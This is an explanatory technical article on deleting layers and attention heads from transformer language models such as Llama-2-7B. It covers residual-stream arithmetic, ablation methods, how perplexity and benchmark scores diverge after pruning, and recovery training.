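# Layer removal and head removal: what deletion experiments show about depth and width redundancy in large language models

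## Layers, heads and the question of which can be deleted

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Most are decoder-only transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same structure but different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each layer updates a numerical representation of the text and passes it on. Within each layer, a few dozen attention heads work in parallel to move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

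In layer removal and head removal experiments, researchers delete some of a trained model's layers or heads and measure how much worse it performs. The remaining network may produce only noise, as networks of some older designs do. Transformers tolerate deletion better because of how each layer computes its output.

### The arithmetic of a layer

Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023 with downloadable weights, is a convenient example. It has 32 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer, 4,096 numbers to describe each token, 11,008 units in each feed-forward sublayer and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Cancedda 2024, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*).

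An embedding table first turns each token into a row of 4,096 numbers, so a text of $n$ tokens becomes a matrix $X_0$ with $n$ rows and 4,096 columns. Layer $l$ then turns $X_{l-1}$ into $X_l$ in two steps:

$$Y_l = X_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(X_{l-1}))$$

$$X_l = Y_l + \mathrm{FFN}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Y_l))$$

$\mathrm{Attn}_l$ is the attention sublayer, which contains the heads. $\mathrm{FFN}_l$ is the feed-forward sublayer, often called the MLP, and it processes each token separately. $\mathrm{Norm}$ is a rescaling step. The usual count treats each attention and feed-forward pair as one layer, so Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. Some papers call each sublayer a layer, which would give it 64.

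The plus signs matter most here. Neither sublayer replaces the matrix it receives; each computes a change and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running matrix the residual stream and point out that it is simply the embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Write $A_l$ and $F_l$ for the outputs of the two sublayers, and the stream at the end of Llama-2-7B is a sum of 65 terms:

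$$X_{32} = X_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{32} (A_l + F_l)$$

After one more normalisation, an unembedding matrix converts each row of $X_{32}$ into 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

Normalisation keeps the numbers that enter a sublayer on a steady scale. The older form, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the 4,096 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed dropping the subtraction. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, adopts their version, RMSNorm:

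$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}} \odot \gamma$$

In this formula $d$ is 4,096, $\gamma$ is a learned vector of 4,096 gains and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry.

The position of the normalisation step affects deletion. In the two update equations, $\mathrm{Norm}$ acts only on the copy of the stream that enters a sublayer and leaves the stream itself unchanged. This arrangement is called pre-norm. The original transformer of 2017 used post-norm, which normalised the sum after each addition and so rescaled the whole stream twice per layer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports that pre-norm is now standard because exploding gradients make post-norm training unstable.

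### Heads as terms in a sum

Attention is the only step in which one token's row can affect another's. Let $Z$ be the normalised stream that enters the sublayer. Head $h$ computes a table of weights $P_h$, with one row and one column per token, and uses it to mix information across tokens:

$$P_h = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(Z W_Q^h)(Z W_K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{128}}\right), \qquad H_h = P_h \, Z \, W_V^h \, W_O^h$$

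The query, key and value matrices $W_Q^h$, $W_K^h$ and $W_V^h$ each shrink a row from 4,096 numbers to 128, which is 4,096 divided by the 32 heads. The output matrix $W_O^h$ expands the result back to 4,096. A mask forces the weights on later tokens to zero, and the weights in each row of $P_h$ add up to one, so each row of $H_h$ is a weighted average over the current and earlier tokens, mapped back into the stream. (Llama also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, which the formula leaves out.)

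The sublayer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Z) = \sum_{h=1}^{32} H_h$$

Textbooks usually set the 32 results of 128 numbers side by side instead, and multiply the long row by a single output matrix of 4,096 by 4,096. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to summing the heads' separate contributions, because the matrix can be cut into 32 blocks, one for each head. Software tends to use the single matrix because one large multiplication is faster. The sum is more useful for studying deletion because it shows that the heads in one layer do not depend on each other's outputs.

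The feed-forward sublayer applies the same function to every row. In Llama models that function is SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(z) = (\mathrm{Swish}(z W_1) \odot z W_3)\, W_2$$

$W_1$ and $W_3$ map 4,096 numbers to 11,008, and $W_2$ maps them back. Swish is a smooth curve that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and follows the input for large positive ones. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on the family's first generation, sets the width at two thirds of four times the stream's width, which is about 10,923, and rounds up to the next multiple of 256, which is 11,008. This sublayer's output is also a sum, with one term per unit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes each term as the unit's activation times its own fixed row of output weights.

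### What is left after a deletion

If a researcher deletes layer 20, the terms $A_{20}$ and $F_{20}$ disappear and the two update equations reduce to $X_{20} = X_{19}$. Every layer takes in and returns $n$ rows of 4,096 numbers, so layer 21 can take $X_{19}$ as its input, and the remaining 31 layers fit together without adjustment.

Deleting a head is an even smaller change. The sublayer sums 31 head outputs instead of 32 and still returns 4,096 numbers per token. In Llama-2-7B, each head has its own query, key, value and output matrices, so all four can be removed. In the 70-billion-parameter version, as Cancedda notes, 64 heads share 8 sets of key and value matrices, so deleting a single head frees only its query and output weights.

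Networks tolerate the loss of a layer better when layers add to their input than when they replace it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) showed this in image classifiers, before anyone tried it on large language models, in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. One was a 15-layer VGG network, in which each layer's output replaces its input, and the other was a 110-layer residual network, whose 54 modules add their outputs to a running signal much as a transformer's sublayers do. They deleted one layer or module at a time, without retraining. The VGG network fell to chance level whichever layer they removed. Most deletions made no noticeable difference to the residual network, though removing one of the few modules that shrink the image hurt performance somewhat more.

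The equations guarantee that the shortened network runs. They do not guarantee that it runs well, because the terms of the sum depend on one another. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a toy transformer of two layers. It has no feed-forward sublayers and no normalisation, and each layer does nothing but multiply by a matrix, $M_1$ or $M_2$. With $x$ as the embedding and $W_U$ as the unembedding matrix, the scores are

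$$x W_U + x M_1 W_U + x M_2 W_U + x M_1 M_2 W_U$$

Deleting layer 1 removes two of the four terms: its direct contribution, $x M_1 W_U$, and $x M_1 M_2 W_U$, which layer 2 computed from layer 1's output. In a real model, with 32 layers and non-linear steps in them, the deletion also gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so they compute something different.

Normalisation adds a further complication. RMSNorm divides by the size of the whole stream, so removing one term changes the divisor and rescales every other term. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a variable reweighting of the remaining contributions. The effect may be small for one head among a thousand, but it means that subtracting a component's term in a calculation only approximates deleting the component from the model.

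How far these equations apply beyond Llama depends partly on where a model applies its norms. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, sorted 16 open models by where they normalise. Twelve are pre-norm, including three generations of Llama, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B normalise both the input and the output of each sublayer, and the two OLMo 2 models normalise only the output. None of the 16 normalises the stream itself, so skipping a layer works the same way in each. Removing a head works differently in the four models that normalise sublayer outputs, because the norm acts on the sum of the heads, so dropping one rescales the others. Two of the pre-norm models, Phi-2 and Pythia, also run their attention and feed-forward sublayers in parallel on the same stream, so the feed-forward update does not depend on the attention update from the same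 layer.

Some of the newest large models have changed the stream itself. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the stream consists of several parallel copies, and the update for layer $l$ is

$$S_l = T_l \, S_{l-1} + D_l \, G_l(R_l \, S_{l-1})$$

Here $S_l$ is the full set of copies after layer $l$ and $G_l$ is the layer's own computation (an attention or a feed-forward module). $R_l$ combines the copies into the input of $G_l$, $D_l$ distributes its output among them, and $T_l$ mixes the copies with each other. Removing $G_l$ leaves $T_l \, S_{l-1}$ rather than $S_{l-1}$, so an experimenter has to decide whether to remove the mixing step too. Kimi K3, a 93-layer model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is further from the standard design because it has no single running sum from which to remove a layer's output. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the model as grouping its layers into eight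 blocks, with each sublayer's input a learned weighting of the current block's running state, the summaries of earlier blocks and the original embedding.

### Depth and width

A model's depth is its number of layers. Its width is the size of each layer, which in a transformer means the number of heads, feed-forward units and stream dimensions. Depth removal deletes whole layers or sublayers and leaves the rest at full size. Width removal shrinks the layers without changing how many there are. For instance, the width-pruned Llama-2-7B in *Compression Trinity* (2026) has 5,504 feed-forward units per layer, down from 11,008 in the original.

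Heads and feed-forward units are local to a layer, so a researcher can remove them from one layer without altering the weights of the next. But every sublayer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so removing one of the stream's 4,096 dimensions means cutting a row or column out of every weight matrix in the model.

The sizes of these parts differ enormously. The counts below follow from Cancedda's dimensions by multiplication; the whole model has about 6.74 billion weights.

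| Part of Llama-2-7B | How many | Weights in one | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | 202.4 million | 3.0% |
| Attention sublayer | 32 | 67.1 million | 1.0% |
| Feed-forward sublayer | 32 | 135.3 million | 2.0% |
| Attention head | 1,024 | 2.1 million | 0.03% |
| Stream dimension | 4,096 | 1.6 million | 0.02% |
| Feed-forward unit | 352,256 | 12,288 | 0.0002% |

Deleting one layer removes about as many weights as deleting 96 heads, which is every head in three layers. All 1,024 heads together hold just under a third of the model's weights. Removing ten layers is therefore a much larger intervention than removing ten heads, and anyone comparing depth with width has to hold something other than the number of components fixed, such as the number of weights removed.

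### The question

Deletion experiments test how much of a trained model can be removed before it gets noticeably worse, and whether it matters if the cuts reduce depth or width. One reason to run them is to make models smaller and faster. Llama-2-7B takes up about 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and each layer removed saves 0.4 gigabytes. Removing layers also shortens the computation, since layers run one after another while the heads in a layer run in parallel. The other reason is to learn how a model spreads its work. All 32 layers of Llama-2-7B have the same design, but training could give each its own job or leave several doing much the same thing. Deletion is a crude way to find out, but it takes little compute and works on any model whose weights are available.

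In February 2024, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Shortened LLaMA* that most work on shrinking language models cut width alone or a blend of width and depth, with little comparison of width against depth. A month later, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued in *ShortGPT* that language models have more redundancy in depth than in width. They more tentatively suggested that this redundancy is universal across language models, including ones that are not transformers. A part is redundant in this sense if removing it causes little loss of performance on some stated test. Such a result does not show that the part did nothing, or explain why the loss was small. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results. A survey of the field in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) covers many reports of redundant middle and late layers, along with newer work in which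 researchers question whether redundancy is a fixed property of a trained network.

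## Choosing how to delete a layer or a head

Researchers use "deleting" for several operations that can give different results for the same layer or head. Some remove its output from the sum that makes up the residual stream. Others replace that output with an average, a value from another text or the output of a small substitute. The right choice depends on whether the aim is a smaller model or an estimate of what the layer or head contributes.

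### Removing a layer

The quickest test is to skip the layer by passing $X_{l-1}$ straight to layer $l+1$. The layer's weights stay in memory and the change takes one line to undo, so one loaded copy of Llama-2-7B is enough to test all 32 layers in turn. Skipping shows how well the model performs when the layer adds nothing.

Deleting the weights gives the same predictions and lets researchers measure how much the removal reduces model size and latency. In *SHIFT-LLM*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reduced the model from 8.03 to 6.29 billion weights and its latency from 58.3 to 44.7 milliseconds.

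A stand-in puts back an approximation of the update that the missing layer would have added:

$$\hat{X}_l = X_{l-1} + X_{l-1} M + c$$

Here $M$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $c$ is a row of 4,096 numbers added to every token. If both are zero, the layer is simply skipped. If only $M$ is zero, the stand-in is a constant bias. Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested this version in *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs* under the name "emulated update". They ran the intact model on calibration text, averaged each layer's updates, and added that average in place of each dropped layer.

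They compared the constant with a low-rank map, a product of two thin matrices trained by gradient descent to replace the layer. The constant raised scores on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, by five points or more at some levels of removal. The trained map did about as well on Llama-2-7B but worse on Mistral 7B, partly, they suspect, because it overfitted its training text. With the constant, accuracy still collapsed at the same number of removed layers.

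Bahri and colleagues fitted $M$ and $c$ without any gradient training. They ran the intact model on 256 text samples and recorded, for each token $i$, the row $h_i$ that entered the layer and the update $u_i$ that the layer added. They then solved a regression in one step:

$$\min_{M,\,c}\ \sum_i \lVert h_i M + c - u_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \left(\lVert M \rVert^2 + \lVert c \rVert^2\right)$$

Finally they compressed $M$ to rank 64, so that the stand-in needs less than 0.25% of the layer's own computation. The benefit depended heavily on which layers they had removed. When they removed the eight deepest layers of Llama-3.1-8B other than the last, the stand-ins reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 1,179 to 51. When they instead removed the eight layers that changed the direction of the stream least, the stand-ins reduced it from 162 to 34. Both results are still poor, since *Prune, Update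 and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) measured about 6.4 for the intact model on the same dataset. On Vicuna-7B, the stand-ins for the deepest layers raised perplexity from 44 to 71. Bahri and colleagues think some layers make updates too complex for a map that treats each token separately.

On Qwen2-1.5B, fitting the layer's whole output instead of just its update lowered average accuracy from 46.9% to 37.0%, even though the two formulas can express the same functions. Accuracy with no correction was 45.8%. The penalty $\lambda$ is a likely reason for the drop. It pulls the fitted matrix towards zero, which brings the result closer to a plain skip when the matrix predicts the update, but erases part of the stream when it predicts the whole output.

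Good performance after replacing a layer with a stand-in is weaker evidence of redundancy than good performance after skipping the layer, because it shows only that something simpler can substitute for it. A constant stand-in is still a useful diagnostic. If it recovers most of the lost performance, most of the damage from skipping the layer came from removing a fixed offset, and little came from losing the layer's response to the particular text.

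### Removing a head

A head's output $H_h$ is one term in the attention sublayer's sum, so a researcher can replace that term and run the rest of the model as usual. Methods differ in what they replace it with.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros and measures how the model performs without it. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) and *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) both zero the head's output vector (128 numbers in Llama-2-7B) before it reaches the output matrix. Zeroing the head's key matrix instead would make all its attention scores equal, so softmax would spread the weight evenly and the head would still add an average over all the tokens so far to the residual stream.

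Structural deletion removes a head's weights from the model. Men and colleagues did this in the first version of ShortGPT, removing one head at a time and adjusting the output projection so that the sublayer's output kept its shape. In Llama-2-7B, removing a head shortens the concatenated head outputs from 4,096 numbers to 3,968. The output matrix has to lose the matching 128 rows, which leaves it at 3,968 by 4,096. The predictions are the same as under zero ablation, because those 128 rows would only have multiplied zeros. Researchers can therefore use zero ablation to decide which heads to cut, and need to delete the weights only to save memory and computation.

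Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a sample of text, so it tests whether the output's variation from one text to another matters. If a head always wrote the same vector, mean ablation would have no effect, even if the model could not work without that vector.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another text, drawn at random, so the value is realistic but belongs to the wrong text. Counterfactual ablation is a more targeted version, where the other text differs from the original only in the detail under study. To study two-digit addition, for instance, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) pairs each problem with another that has the same format but different numbers. This method tests whether the head carries that particular information, but researchers have to design suitable pairs for every task.

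### A worked example

In a simple example, one token's residual stream has two dimensions and enters an attention sublayer as $(1, 1)$. Three heads add $(3, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$, so with all three in place the result is $(5, 3)$. A run over calibration text has given the average output of each head.

| Head | Output on this token | Average output | Stream after zero ablation | Distance moved | Stream after mean ablation | Distance moved |
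|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 3) | 3 | (5, 3) | 0 |
| B | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (5, 1) | 2 | (5, 2) | 1 |
| C | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (4, 3) | 1 | (3, 3) | 2 |

Zero ablation ranks the heads A, B, C, and mean ablation ranks them C, B, A. Head A writes the same vector whatever the text, so its output carries no information about this token. Zeroing it still moves the stream far from the ones later layers were trained on, which all contained its $(3, 0)$. Head C writes little here, so zeroing it barely changes the stream. But its usual output points the other way, so replacing its output with the mean changes the stream the most.

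Averaged over many tokens, the pattern is simpler. Let $\mu$ be a head's average output and $V$ the average squared distance of its outputs from $\mu$. The average squared distance that each method moves the stream is then

$$\text{zero: } \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + V \qquad \text{mean: } V \qquad \text{resample: } 2V$$

Zero ablation measures the effect of losing both the constant part of a head's output and its variation. Resampling counts the variation twice, because both the original output and its replacement vary. Skipping a layer is zero ablation applied to a whole layer, and Siddiqui and colleagues' constant is the layer-level counterpart of mean ablation.

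Distance is only a rough guide to damage, since later layers may ignore some directions in the stream and react strongly to others.

### How much the choice changes the result

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls mean ablation slightly more principled than zeroing because an activation of zero has no special meaning. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two reasons why replacing a component's output can make a model worse. The first is deletion, in which the model loses information it was using. The second is what they call spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later parts of the model, either because it resembles the output for a different input or because it is inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training.

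One example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, which relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If the component stopped giving information, the sensible output would be 50% for each label, for a loss of about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite, even though the component carries the same information in both cases.

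Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, and uses gradient descent to find that constant. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better, because a random value cannot have a lower average loss than the best single value. The component's mean output would be the best constant if everything after the component were linear and the loss were squared error, but language models meet neither condition.

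Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 heads. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They ablated each head and feed-forward sublayer separately and measured how far the predictions moved from the intact model's. They used counterfactual ablation, with different names in the prompt, as a reference.

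| Replacement | Average loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the loss under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. By Li and Janson's definition the rest is spoofing, so zeroing overstated the importance of a typical component about ninefold. That figure comes from one small model and one narrow task. The results may also favor optimal ablation slightly, because all the prompts share a few templates and a constant fitted to them can encode what the templates have in common. This worries me less for the rankings than for the sizes of the losses, and the rankings also put zero ablation last.

 

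Details of the procedure can distort the result too. Li and Janson did not zero the first position, because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and heads often attend to it when no other token stands out. They computed averages separately for each position but pooled the late positions, because only the longest prompt reaches the last one and an average there would be that prompt's own output.

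Other comparisons mostly agree that zeroing is the harshest option. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a cut-down model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablating one head at a time could identify GPT-2-small's backup heads, which compensate when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, zero ablation scored 0.603, resampling 0.691 and mean ablation 0.753.

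Zeroing can also make heads look less important. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model retained 69.9% of its accuracy when every head outside one set was zeroed. Zeroing that set alone reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. According to the paper, other heads may duplicate the set's work, or zeroing those other heads may remove interference.

The choice of ablation method matters less when a few heads have a large effect. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The score fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Removing five random heads lowered the score by about 6%.

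A collapse under zero ablation is harder to interpret. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed small groups of heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Zeroing one group, which they had identified using trivia questions, reduced the scores on all four maths and science tests to zero. The heads may have been essential to everything the model did, or zeroing them may have produced a residual stream that later layers could not process. Repeating the test with mean ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

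The loss under zero ablation is the relevant one for someone who plans to ship the smaller model, because a deleted head adds nothing. The exception is a model that keeps the deleted heads' average outputs. If each head has one average for all positions, the averages of all the deleted heads in a sublayer add up to a single row of 4,096 numbers, which takes almost no memory to store. The losses under zero and mean ablation both describe the model before any recovery training, which *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) treats as a necessary part of real pruning.

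### Heads that share keys and values

Many newer models, including the largest Llama 2, use grouped-query attention, in which groups of query heads share key and value matrices. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and having fewer key-value heads reduces the memory this takes. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer (*QK-Wanda*, 2026), so each key-value head serves four query heads.

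Query heads that share key and value matrices can still be ablated individually, because each produces its own output, which a researcher can set to zero or to its average. Removing the weights is more awkward. In Llama 3.1-8B, removing one query head frees 1.05 million weights but leaves the key-value cache at its full size. Removing all four heads in a group, along with their shared key and value matrices, frees 5.2 million weights.

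In grouped-query attention, *EfficientLLM* (2025) keeps a shared key and value while any of their query heads remains, and deletes them with the last one. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) follows the same rule, and divides the score of the shared weights among the query heads so that it isn't counted several times. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues instead treat a key-value head and all its query heads as one unit, and remove the units whose deletion raises perplexity least. To save computation, they remove as many units per round as one layer originally had before measuring again. They believe theirs is the first head-pruning method to handle grouped-query attention, although *EfficientLLM* had already described the case for models pruned during pretraining.

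Removing query heads in groups is a coarser test than removing them one by one, and it can make a model appear to have fewer removable heads. Llama 3.1-8B has 1,024 query heads in 256 groups of four, and a group with one vital head has to stay even if the other three are unneeded.

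## Choosing a test that can show the damage

Men and colleagues removed 9 of the 32 layers from a copy of Llama-2-7B that stores each weight in 4 bits. Its score on MMLU, the four-option exam, barely changed, from 43.17% to 43.35%, but its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 40.78. Judged by MMLU alone, the nine layers did almost nothing, yet the higher perplexity means the model became much worse at predicting text. Interpreting this result requires knowing how each score is calculated.

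### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that already exists. The experimenter runs a passage through the model once and records, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

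A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. The loss is easier to compare across deletions because each doubling of perplexity adds about 0.69 to it.

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their widely used testing program, the LM Evaluation Harness, computes these scores. Perplexities are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, because each tokenizer splits the same text into a different number of tokens, but deletion experiments keep the tokenizer the same. The harness cuts long texts into separate windows, and the first tokens of each window are hard to predict because little context precedes them. Shorter windows therefore give higher perplexity, so the intact and shortened models need the same window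 length.

### Multiple-choice accuracy

In most multiple-choice tests the model does not write anything. The experimenter computes the probability that the model assigns to each option after reading the question, and counts the most probable option as its answer. If an option $a$ consists of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and $q$ is the question, the score is

$$\ln P(a \mid q) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln P(a_j \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

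The usual MMLU prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the score compares the probabilities of the four letters at a single position in the text. Some versions compare the probabilities of the full answers instead. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because each extra token lowers the summed log-probability, so some versions divide the sum by the answer's length.

The way a multiple-choice test is prompted can change a model's score more than removing several layers does. Biderman and colleagues measured 41.3% on MMLU for Llama-2-7B and 58.6% for Mistral 7B when they compared answer letters, but 39.8% and 48.3% when they compared answer texts. If a study measures a shortened model but copies the intact model's score from another paper, the difference may come from the prompts. Biderman and colleagues also give a 95% margin of ±0.8 points for Llama-2-7B, so a gain of 0.18 points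 after removing nine layers is indistinguishable from no change.

### Generated answers

In a generative test, the model has to write its answer. It receives a question, often after a few solved examples, and adds one token at a time until it reaches a stopping point. A script then extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one or, for programming problems, runs the model's code against a set of tests. This format is closer to how people use language models, and a model that guesses at random scores about zero. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) draws the solved examples with a fixed random seed so that every model being compared gets the same ones.

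The main difficulty is that a wrong score can have several causes. The model may have made a mistake, written the right answer in a form the scoring script cannot read, or never stopped writing. Biderman and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell these apart unless the experimenter publishes the model's outputs. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) separates them for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with 60% of its individual weights set to zero. On hard maths problems that the intact model had solved, 72% of the damaged model's attempts never finished reasoning, 8% finished with a wrong answer, and 20% were correct.

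Scores on text-generation tests can also differ a lot between setups. In the first version of ShortGPT, Men and colleagues reported that removing 27.1% of Llama-2-7B cut its score on XSum, a summarisation test, from 19.40 to 0.67. The 2025 version gives a fall from 18.54 to 11.13 for the same share. Changes in prompting or scoring are the most likely reason.

### How the scores come apart

The disagreement is clearest for the 4-bit Llama-2-7B because Men and colleagues measured that model at seven depths. They removed the layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least and measured perplexity on PG19, a collection of old books. The loss per token in this table is the natural logarithm of their perplexity.

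| Layers left | Perplexity | Loss per token | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 2.08 | 43.17 |
| 31 | 8.37 | 2.12 | 42.88 |
| 29 | 9.44 | 2.24 | 42.31 |
| 28 | 10.24 | 2.33 | 41.62 |
| 27 | 11.42 | 2.44 | 43.17 |
| 24 | 22.29 | 3.10 | 41.68 |
| 23 | 40.78 | 3.71 | 43.35 |

The loss increases with every cut. Removing the first five layers raises it by 0.35 per token in total, and removing the next four raises it by another 1.27. With nine layers gone, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token has fallen from about 12.5% to 2.5%. MMLU stays within a two-point range and shows no trend. The pruned model processes 19% more tokens per second.

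The flat MMLU score is partly due to chance. In another comparison in the same paper, removing 27.1% of a 4-bit Llama-2-7B lowered its MMLU score from 44.9% to 42.4%, which is still a small drop for a model with five times the perplexity.

MMLU can miss the damage because it only compares four probabilities with each other. Suppose the intact model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and the shortened model gives them 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, with the rest spread over tokens that are not valid answers. If A is correct, both models get credit for choosing it, but the loss on that token rises from 0.92 to 3.22. If the shortened model had to write its answer, it might well write something other than a letter.

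In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored MMLU three ways while removing single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Two scores used the probabilities the models assigned to given answers, and with these only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. The questions were the same, so the scoring method alone changed which layers looked redundant. Some of the extra drop could come from answers in the wrong format, which would be milder damage than lost knowledge.

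*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds a similar gap after individual weights are removed. It tests each model on the same questions with and without a list of candidate answers. After pruning, many answers that the original model could produce unaided became "recognition-only", meaning that the model could still pick them from a list but no longer generate them. In one heavily pruned Qwen model, the effect was very small in English but large in Swahili. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer too.

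A pruned model with low perplexity may still be damaged. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites the LLM-KICK benchmark, in which pruning methods that removed 25 to 30% of the weights barely raised perplexity but significantly lowered scores on tests of knowledge. With some methods that remove weights in a fixed pattern, models lost over 97% of their accuracy on factual questions. Perplexity averages over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text do not depend on a rare fact, so losing many such facts may hardly change the average. Perplexity also scores a text that someone else wrote, whereas in generation, as *CompressionBench* (2026) notes, the model has to continue from its own earlier choices. In that paper, AI agents compressed language models, and some of the pruned models gave repetitive or truncated answers to programming problems.

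### Retention above chance

Researchers often report retention, the score after removal divided by the score before it. On multiple-choice tests this makes a model look better than it is, because even a model that has lost everything can guess. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level first:

$$\text{chance-corrected retention} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{chance}}{\text{score before} - \text{chance}}$$

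Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* uses the same subtraction for a public leaderboard. It rescales each score to (score − chance) / (100 − chance) and sets scores below chance to zero. Dividing the shortened model's rescaled score by the intact model's cancels the 100 − chance and leaves the formula above.

For example, PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, so chance is 50%. Men and colleagues report that the full-precision Llama-2-7B scored 77.91% intact and 66.43% with nine layers removed. Plain retention is 66.43 / 77.91, or 85%. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a chance-corrected retention of 16.43 / 27.91, or 59%, so the model lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing.

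The correction matters most for badly damaged models. LLM-Pruner, a method that mainly removes width, cut the same model's MMLU score from 45.39% to 23.33%. That counts as 51% plain retention, even though the pruned model did slightly worse than guessing. Tests that the intact model already fails can't detect damage, but they still raise average retention. On CMNLI, a Chinese test with three possible labels, intact Llama-2-7B scored 32.99%, which is about chance. The shortened model scored 32.95%, which adds a retention of 99.9% to the average.

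The chance score can differ from one divided by the number of options. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ, a yes/no test, are "yes", so a model that always answers yes scores 62%. The corrected figure is unreliable when the intact model scores only a few points above chance, because small random changes in the score then cause large changes in the ratio.

### What recovery training brings back

The studies described so far tested models immediately after deletion. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) examined how much performance four instruction-tuned models regain through recovery training: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They removed about a quarter of each model's layers, either those that changed the residual stream's direction least or the last layers.

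For recovery training, they took only the prompts from two public datasets, Alpaca (about 50,000 prompts) and Dolci (about 90,000). They had the intact model answer these prompts and trained the shortened model on its answers. They used QLoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so the whole procedure fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The intact model's answers worked much better than the datasets' own. On Alpaca prompts, Llama's average retention on multiple-choice tests was 91.4% after training on the intact model's answers and 65.5% after training on Alpaca's original answers.

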